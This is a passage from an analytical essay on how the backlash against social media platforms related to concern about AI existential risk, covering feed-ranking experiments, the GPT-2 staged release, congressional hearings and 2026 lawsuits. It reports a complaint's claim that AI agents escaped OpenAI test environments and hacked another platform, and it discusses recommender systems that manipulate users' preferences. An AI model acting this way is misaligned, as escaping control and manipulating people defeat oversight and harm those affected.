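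Carroll and colleagues experimented only on simulated systems, in a setting chosen so that the planning system would act on its incentive to manipulate. They warned that real settings might not have that property, and wrote that the extent of manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured". CITRIS, a University of California research institute, nevertheless publicised the work as revealing that "certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences".

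### Audits of YouTube

By 2018 Zeynep Tufekci was calling YouTube a great radicaliser, because it seemed to recommend ever more extreme videos to keep people watching. Researchers have since tested this mainly with bots, programs that watch videos and record what the site recommends next. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) describes two early audits that seem to conflict. One, from 2020, found that a user could reach extremist channels by following recommendations. The other, by Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev in 2019, found that the site favoured mainstream media over fringe channels. Both could be right, since users may be able to reach extremist videos through recommendations even if few recommendations lead there.

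In *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 bots to test what YouTube recommends. YouTube recommended videos that matched the partisan bots’ politics. As the bots followed the recommendations, the videos did not become meaningfully more extreme, but a growing proportion came from conspiracy channels and other problematic sources, especially for bots with right-wing viewing habits.

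A bot that always follows recommendations behaves unlike most people, who also search, subscribe and arrive through links. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues therefore had bots start by watching the same videos as a real person. One bot then continued with what that person had watched next, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the bots following recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than the person's own choices, the opposite of what would be expected if the recommendations were radicalising people. The difference was greatest for the heaviest consumers of partisan material. When bots with a history of heavy partisan viewing switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video stopped reflecting their earlier viewing after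 about 30 videos.

This is good evidence that people's own preferences now explain most partisan viewing on YouTube. But it covers the period after YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019, so it can't show that the critics of 2017 and 2018 were wrong about the site as it was then.

Users' preferences also do not fully explain what YouTube recommends. For *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) sent bots with no viewing history to the news section of YouTube in France during the 2022 presidential campaign, and collected 1.31 million recommendations over some 12,000 sessions. The recommendations favoured independent YouTube creators over newspapers and radio stations, and gave disproportionate prominence to far-left and far-right politicians. Because the bots had no history, earlier user behaviour could not have caused this. An American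 audit with 360 bots, *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023), reached the conclusion in its title, so the political direction of recommendations evidently varies with the place and the method.

None of these audits tests whether YouTube changes people's tastes, because they used bots, which have no tastes to change. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of YouTube and gave nearly 9,000 participants the kinds of recommendations that critics feared. These had limited effects on participants' political opinions. But participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, whereas Russell was describing a change over months or years.

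### Experiments on real feeds

Longer experiments have changed the feeds of existing users. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta tried replacing Facebook's and Instagram's ranking with newest-first order, removing reshared posts, and reducing posts from like-minded sources. None of the changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Turning the algorithm off had no measurable effect on users' politics, as in the Meta studies. But turning it on for people who had not been using it made them 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations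 into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Neither change affected which party users supported or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and users responded by following conservative activists. They kept following those accounts after the algorithm was turned off, so returning to a chronological feed did not undo its influence. This is the best evidence from a real platform for one part of Russell's mechanism, that what people see today affects what they choose to see later. It isn't evidence that X's algorithm promoted those posts because of their effect on users' later choices. The algorithm may have promoted them only because they got more replies that day.

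Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a finding that fits the simpler explanation. Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked 715 users of X about their values and compared the feed X chose for them with posts from the accounts they followed. X was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values, apparently because people reply to things that annoy them. Such a system would be exploiting reactions its users already had and would not need to change their tastes. This is a clear case of Christiano's worry that a measure will diverge from what people care about. Similarly, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which a popularity-based ranking, which did not have to plan, polarised its audience when it was personalised and also rewarded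 engagement.

Ranking can also affect how people feel about their political opponents. In 2024 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues changed how often 1,256 X users saw posts expressing hatred of the other party or hostility to democracy. After ten days, this had shifted users' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2024).

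The longest of these experiments came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley to study how to keep advanced AI under control. In January 2024 the center offered $60,000 in prizes for better ranking methods (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2024). Stray, Baker and colleagues then tested five methods on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 election (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026). A browser extension rearranged people's feeds, for example to promote posts that both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable.

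After up to six months, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one had narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. American polarisation has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so the experiment reversed roughly two and a half years of growth. The new feeds reduced time spent on Facebook and Reddit by less than half a minute a day and increased it slightly on X. They had no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence, and people reported somewhat worse experiences. The polarisation result was one of ten main results and only just passed the usual statistical threshold, so it could be partly luck, though it is close to Piccardi's.

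Together these experiments make it likely that engagement-based ranking has some harmful effects, mostly small ones over the periods studied. They fall far short of supporting Russell's remarks about fascism and NATO. To test his claim about manipulation, a researcher would have to randomly assign users to a system that plans ahead or a short-sighted one, then track both groups' tastes for months and check whether the first system had sacrificed clicks at the start. None of these studies did that, and doing it would be very hard without a platform's cooperation. Until someone does, the social media example is useful for explaining how a misaligned system could behave, but it is poor evidence that any system has already behaved that way.

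### *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*

Russell continued to ask whether anyone can control AI, now with a new example, while other researchers turned to the question of who controls it. In February 2018, 26 people from 14 institutions published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report of about 100 pages on how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI over the following five years. Its lead authors were Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The other authors included Allan Dafoe, as well as Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who were both then at OpenAI. They worked with specialists in computer security and civil liberties, some of whom had no particular interest in human extinction.

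The report divided the threats into three kinds of security:

- Digital security covered hacking. A criminal who now has to research each victim before writing a convincing fraudulent email could have software write thousands of them.
- Physical security covered attacks with drones and other machines. In one scenario, a robot joins the cleaning robots at a government ministry and does its job normally until it recognises the finance minister's face, then explodes.
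- Political security covered surveillance, propaganda and deception. The examples included forged videos of politicians, personalised messages to voters in swing districts, and the use of platforms' ranking algorithms to steer people towards or away from certain material.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that AI would make existing attacks cheaper and therefore more common, allow some new ones, and make attacks more precise and harder to trace. It recommended that researchers think about misuse before publishing, and suggested that some work might need a risk assessment first or a limited release.

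The report's section on political security appeared a few days after Robert Mueller indicted the Internet Research Agency and less than a month before the Cambridge Analytica story broke. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, three months after the American election and before Facebook had disclosed the Russian advertisements. So the scandals of late 2017 and 2018 can't have prompted the project, although the election may have influenced its contents.

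*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* is stronger evidence than Russell's book that researchers reframed AI risk. People at two institutes devoted to existential risk helped to write it, and it deals at length with the deliberate use of AI for fraud, drone attacks and propaganda. But it presents these as one part of the subject. It expressly leaves out some dangers that arise without malice, such as competitors cutting corners on safety in a race to build AI, and calls them real and urgent. Two of its three categories also had little to do with the platforms, and Hawking and his co-authors had already put autonomous weapons first on their list in 2014. The techlash may have drawn more readers to the material on propaganda, but it did not prompt the rest of the report.

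### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

A year later OpenAI put the recommendation about limited release into practice. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from about eight million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for several paragraphs in a matching style. Its best-known sample was a news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes.

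OpenAI normally published its models, but it withheld the full version of GPT-2 because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". Its examples were misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. It did not suggest that GPT-2 might resist correction or pursue goals of its own. It released four versions over nearly nine months, from smallest to largest by number of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

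| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

(OpenAI at first gave the two smallest figures as 117 million and 345 million.)

The delay gave outside researchers time to test how convincing GPT-2's text was. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University showed people news stories and asked whether they were credible. In one group, 72% judged GPT-2's stories credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In a later comparison of GPT-2 versions, readers gave text from the largest an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. By this measure, the last and most controversial step in the release made the text only slightly more convincing.

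People can find a story credible without changing their minds. Brundage, who had by then moved to OpenAI, later reported with Kreps and McCain that reading the generated stories did little to change people's views on foreign policy. Their result agrees with the studies of Russian posts and campaign advertising.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California, however, found that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for their own ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's output, but said this was too low to rely on alone. The rate is too low because most text is genuine. If one post in 100 came from GPT-2, a detector that correctly classified 95% of both genuine and generated posts would flag about five genuine posts for every generated one.

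Many AI researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the full version of its GPT-2 model. Anima Anandkumar, a director of research at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and hype while preventing others from reproducing its results. Academics could not check claims about a model they did not have, while a government or a large company could build its own. In August, two graduate students at Brown University showed that the model could be replicated when they published a full-sized copy, which they said had taken about $50,000 worth of computing. The following month, the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model. When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse".

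The staged release of GPT-2 showed that one company could not keep the technology back for long by acting alone. The caution may still have been useful, since propagandists may have needed more than nine months, or a better model, to exploit it. OpenAI acknowledged that others had already released larger models, but said it had finished the staged release anyway to give developers of future powerful models a test case. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI had predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less as its systems became more capable.

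GPT-2 is therefore a mixed example of reframing. The dangers OpenAI described in public, mainly fake news and fake accounts, came straight from the techlash and would have made much less sense to readers in 2015. But the company was also practising for systems it expected to be far more dangerous. The Guardian's headline on the day of the announcement was *New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators*. It combined the complaint about fake news with the older image of inventors frightened by their own invention.

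## Did the backlash against platforms help existential-risk concern return after 2022?

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 probably did far more than the techlash to revive fear of extinction from AI. The techlash had more influence on what people did about that fear. Some of the best-known critics of Facebook and YouTube began campaigning about AI, and politicians and lawyers who had spent years arguing against social media companies used the same arguments against AI companies.

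### From The Social Dilemma to "The AI Dilemma"

Tristan Harris argued in 2019 that technology was already overwhelming human weaknesses, and he reached a much larger audience in 2020 through the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. In March 2023 he and Aza Raskin, his co-founder at the Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma". Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced them and said *The Social Dilemma* had reached 100 million people in 190 countries. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), Harris and Raskin presented the material to heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco.

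Harris and Raskin called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI, because the software behind a feed learns what will keep each person scrolling. Their argument had three steps:

1. A new technology creates responsibilities that no law yet covers. Americans had no legal right to privacy, for example, until mass-produced cameras made one necessary.
2. If the technology gives its owners power, they will race one another for it.
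3. No company can stop the race alone, so it ends badly unless they coordinate.

Social media companies had competed for attention, and by the time people tried to regulate the platforms, children's friendships, journalism and election campaigns all depended on them. Harris and Raskin called language models the "second contact" and expected companies to compete this time for an intimate place in people's lives. Raskin had tested a chatbot that Snapchat had just added to its app. He posed as a 13-year-old planning a trip with a man 18 years older, and the chatbot replied that the trip sounded like fun.

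Harris and Raskin also told the audience that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from a failure to control AI, and asked who would board a plane if half its engineers gave it those odds. But Harris then said the talk was not about the "AGI apocalypse" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks). Raskin called that danger "a significant and real concern" and moved on to scams, forged voices, blackmail and automated persuasion. They used extinction to show how serious the subject was, but most of their examples were the kinds of harm people already associated with platforms.

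They proposed slowing the public release of language models without stopping research. That would help with a product that harms its users, but it does much less about the danger Stuart Russell had described, because a system that resists correction could be dangerous inside the company that built it.

The comparison with social media also depends partly on weak evidence. Harris blamed simple feed-ranking software for polarisation and the "breakdown of democracy", but experiments on real feeds have found mostly small effects over the periods studied. The point about timing is stronger, because a product is harder to regulate once people depend on it, whether or not it has harmed democracy.

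Harris and Raskin have since moved closer to the older concern about existential risk. In Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, Raskin described a race in which AI builds better AI until there is an "explosion of intelligence". Harris appeared in *The AI Doc*, a documentary due in cinemas in March 2026, according to The Great Simplification's *Ep 214*. Their organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, now has a policy programme for AI, which it presented in *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*.

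### The Senate hearing of May 2023

At a hearing on AI on 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media", according to Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*. He wanted Congress to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real". He had opened the hearing by playing remarks written by ChatGPT, in a voice that software had cloned from his speeches. Five years earlier, Blumenthal had confronted Mark Zuckerberg with Aleksandr Kogan's terms of service.

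Other speakers also compared AI to social media. Senator Dick Durbin recalled that a week earlier the Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved four bills on the abuse of children online, after almost two decades of delay. Christina Montgomery of IBM said the era of AI could not be "another era of move fast and break things", a reference to Facebook's old motto. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, warned that chatbots might shape people's opinions even more than social media could. Courthouse News reported that some members saw AI as a chance to learn from the failure to regulate platforms.

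But the dangers Blumenthal listed were disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment, fraud and cloned voices, and he called the loss of jobs perhaps his "biggest nightmare". Later in the hearing he read Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, a sentence Altman had written in 2015 that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, which reframed a warning about extinction as one about employment.

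In July the same subcommittee heard from Russell, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI. All three had publicly warned of catastrophic risks. Yet the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) emphasised Hawley's questions about supply chains, jobs moving abroad, and large technology companies' role in smaller AI firms. Hawley had long attacked Google and Facebook, and he was asking about the same sort of corporate power.

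Congress was quicker to repeat the lesson of social media than to act on it. Three and a half years after Blumenthal's speech, Swenson (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that Congress had so far stopped short of regulating AI.

### What the critics say

A less flattering explanation is that the campaigners turned to AI because public attention had moved there. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* described a "cottage industry" of technology ethicists who were losing attention to people predicting human extinction and "hastily adjusted their messaging to compete". Its examples were Harris, Yuval Noah Harari, the former Facebook investor Roger McNamee, and Frances Haugen, who leaked Facebook's internal documents in 2021. All four signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which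 asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

Harris and Raskin gave their talk before GPT-4 came out, and so before the letter existed, not a month after it as the article says. They may have been responding to ChatGPT's popularity, but they were not copying the letter's success. Four people are also a small sample of the critics of social media, and signing the letter did not commit anyone to a belief in extinction. Even if all four had wanted publicity, we could not judge from that whether their warnings were right.

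The Daily Beast made a stronger argument against the survey figure. Only about 150 people had answered the question about losing control, or 20% of the survey's respondents and 3% of the 4,271 experts contacted. "Half of AI researchers" therefore meant half of a small group who may not have been typical. Most respondents answered a broader question, and their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome was 5%. When the journalist Kara Swisher raised the problem, Harris replied, "Don't trust one survey", but he used the figure again in The New York Times a few weeks later.

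Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, wrote *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication*, but she mostly leaves the techlash out of her explanation for the return of extinction fears. Her Techdirt review of 2023, which she called the year of AI panic, begins in June 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine told reporters that one of the company's language models was sentient. ChatGPT was released that November. In February 2023, Kevin Roose of The New York Times published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife, and it became one of the newspaper's most-read stories. Two open letters and a TIME cover reading "The End of Humanity" followed.

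Weiss-Blatt also stressed the role of money. By her count, organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to give, had spent half a billion dollars since 2014 on reducing existential risks from AI. Much of this came from one grant-maker, Open Philanthropy. The spending helps to explain why so many researchers and institutes had an argument ready in 2023, but not why the wave of headlines came that year. Open Philanthropy had already given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, in the middle of the techlash, and no comparable wave followed.

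In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt called the panic over AI "so much more extreme" than the one over social media. She had asked AI journalists why. Matthew Hutson of The New Yorker said social media was scary "but still just people being people", whereas AI might have agency of its own. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, thought people understood intuitively that AI could do far more than Facebook. Karen Hao, another technology reporter, came closer to connecting the two panics, saying that long-term fears grew out of real short-term harms, which people expected to get worse.

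### Was ChatGPT enough?

*The Social Dilemma* came out more than two years before ChatGPT and reached a very large audience, so it provides a rough test of whether anger at platforms could revive fear of extinction by itself. If it could, that fear should have risen at least somewhat by early 2022. But in YouGov's British polls, the share who thought AI a likely cause of human extinction barely rose between 2016 and February 2022, then more than doubled by mid-2023.

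Hawley and Harris, who were among the people best placed to credit the techlash, both attributed the renewed concern to the technology itself. Hawley told the May 2023 hearing that it could not have taken place a year earlier, because AI of this kind "had not burst into public consciousness". In an interview transcribed in *Video Link*, Harris told NBC's Lester Holt that ChatGPT's launch was "like firing the starting gun". Leading researchers also gave the concern authority that spring. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May to speak freely about the dangers, and by the end of the month he and Bengio had signed the statement on extinction.

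ChatGPT, GPT-4 and these warnings are enough to explain why the subject returned when it did. The techlash may still have strengthened the response, for instance by giving senators a recent failure that they regretted. A better test would compare countries that had similar access to ChatGPT but very different debates about Facebook.

The techlash could also have made it harder for people who feared extinction to be believed. By 2023 many people had learned to doubt what technology companies said about their own products, and some of the loudest warnings about AI came from the heads of AI companies. Kayser-Bril (2026) argued in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that these executives had talked about extinction to make present harms look small. He contrasted them with the experts for Meta and YouTube, who had just argued in court that the evidence of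 harm was too weak, much as tobacco companies once did.

Kayser-Bril had no evidence of a plan and thought the executives had more likely just noticed that the story was useful. He also wrote that American government documents from 2016 never listed societal collapse among AI's risks. That overlooks the White House report of that year, which discussed superintelligence but set it aside. Still, anyone who remembered Facebook's apologies could understandably share his suspicion.

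### Courts and Congress in 2026

In 2026 both causes reached the courts or Congress, and in one case they did so together.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| March | Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles find against Meta, and in Los Angeles against YouTube too | Consumer harm |
| August | Meta settles with most American states | Consumer harm |
| September | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduce a bill to ban superintelligence | Existential risk |
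| October | Eight state attorneys general sue OpenAI | Consumer harm |
| November | Public Citizen and three other groups sue five AI companies | Both |

The social media cases were about children. On 25 March, one day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The woman said she had become addicted to the platforms as a child, and the jury awarded her $6 million. A judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and the companies appealed in July (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

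Much larger sums soon followed in New Mexico, where the jury set a penalty of $375 million and the judge ordered Meta in August to pay another $567 million. Although the case was about Instagram and Facebook, he also restricted AI chatbots, and he limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, as described in ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026).

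On 26 August Meta agreed to pay 47 states $17 billion and add child-safety measures, according to Associated Press' *Meta Reaches $17B Settlement With States Over Teen Social Media Addiction* (2026). That is more than three times the Federal Trade Commission's 2019 penalty. ABC News reported up to $18 billion and 48 states, perhaps because it included Tennessee, which had sued separately.

These cases were mainly about platform design. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the states argued that Meta had deliberately built features that addicted children. In 2023, Blumenthal had called Section 230 a mistake that Congress should not repeat with AI.

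On 14 October, the attorneys general made a similar argument against OpenAI, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports their allegations that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections". A judge could rule for the states on every claim without considering superintelligence.

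In the suit of 12 November, by contrast, the plaintiffs want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or releasing new models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists three other plaintiffs: Public Citizen, a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971; the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; and the Alliance for Secure AI.

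Matthew Platkin, the first lawyer listed on the complaint, was New Jersey's attorney general in 2023, when the state joined the case against Meta that ended in the August settlement. He is one of the clearest examples of someone whose focus moved from platforms to the danger of uncontrolled AI.

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and lets courts order a company to stop them. Private plaintiffs must normally show that they have already lost money or property because of the practice, which they cannot do for an extinction that has not happened. That may be one reason the complaint opens with recent events. In July, hundreds of AI agents escaped their test environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. The plaintiffs also cite an attempt to hack a university library, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare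 database, and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

The consumer lawyers then quote the industry's own warnings that AI could kill everyone, including Altman's sentence from 2015 and Elon Musk's 2014 remark about summoning the demon. Reporters once treated Musk's remark as celebrity news, but twelve years later the lawyers cite it as evidence that a company knew its product was dangerous. In the complaint, existing harm is the legal basis for the case, and extinction is the reason for demanding a complete halt.

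Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, 2026). The ban is based mainly on existential risk, since it would apply whether or not a system had harmed a consumer. Congress has not passed the bill. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

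### Which warnings move people

Some people who fear extinction from AI now advise campaigners to talk about other issues. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set, so each person saw a given message about three times on average.

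Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Weapons came in the middle, and existential risk came last, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six. Trippenbach and colleagues suggested that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond less to dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

The method measures only relative appeal. Someone who found all 18 messages persuasive would still have had to reject some of them, and nobody had to sign a petition or call a politician. Three sentences are also little evidence for judging a theme, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. In focus groups, people worried about their jobs rarely connected the problem with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

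Internet searches followed a similar pattern. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the open letters and the British summit of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues thought coverage of social media's effects on children had prepared the public for these stories, and many people in their research described social media companies and their leaders as a problem. Their research is some of the best evidence that the techlash helped, though it did not compare people who had followed the platform scandals with people who had not.

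They aim to build public demand for regulation through everyday concerns, hoping the resulting rules will also reduce extreme risks. Whether this works depends on the rules. Independent testing before release could catch both a model that deceives its users and one that resists shutdown, but a limit on children's screen time would do nothing to address resistance to shutdown.

The test also took place nine months before the escape at OpenAI, which provided the kind of recent example of loss of control that Trippenbach and colleagues said was missing. Even so, Public Citizen seems to have followed similar advice. The full headline of its *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks but not extinction. Weiss-Blatt had noticed the same change of language among AI safety groups and considered it a tactic.

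### What follows for 2017–2019

The later alliance shows that the same person or organisation can take up both causes, so the techlash did not make its supporters permanently hostile to talk of extinction. It is much weaker evidence about competition for attention in 2018, when the two worries did not yet concern the same products and an article about Cambridge Analytica had no obvious reason to mention superintelligence.

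Even if the backlash helped concern about existential risk in 2023, it could also have hurt it in 2018. The Facebook scandals could have taken up technology reporters' time for a year and still left behind experienced campaigners, lawyers and senators who were later useful to the AI cause. Harris's career and Platkin's lawsuit don't show how many articles about AI risk reporters would otherwise have written.

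The critics who moved from social media to AI existential risk also did not represent the whole techlash. Meredith Whittaker, who helped organise a walkout by Google's staff in 2018, was as much a part of it as Harris, and in 2023 she called talk of extinction a ghost story. Many critics of the platforms agreed with her.

The direction in which people moved is a little more informative. If the techlash had drawn campaigners away from AI risk, we would expect some to have worked on superintelligence in 2015, switched to Facebook in 2017 or 2018, and returned after ChatGPT. Harris, Blumenthal and Platkin don't fit that pattern, because they had not been working on superintelligence before the techlash. Harris was already criticising the design of Google's products in 2013, a year before Musk's warning, and Blumenthal and Platkin came to AI from consumer protection.
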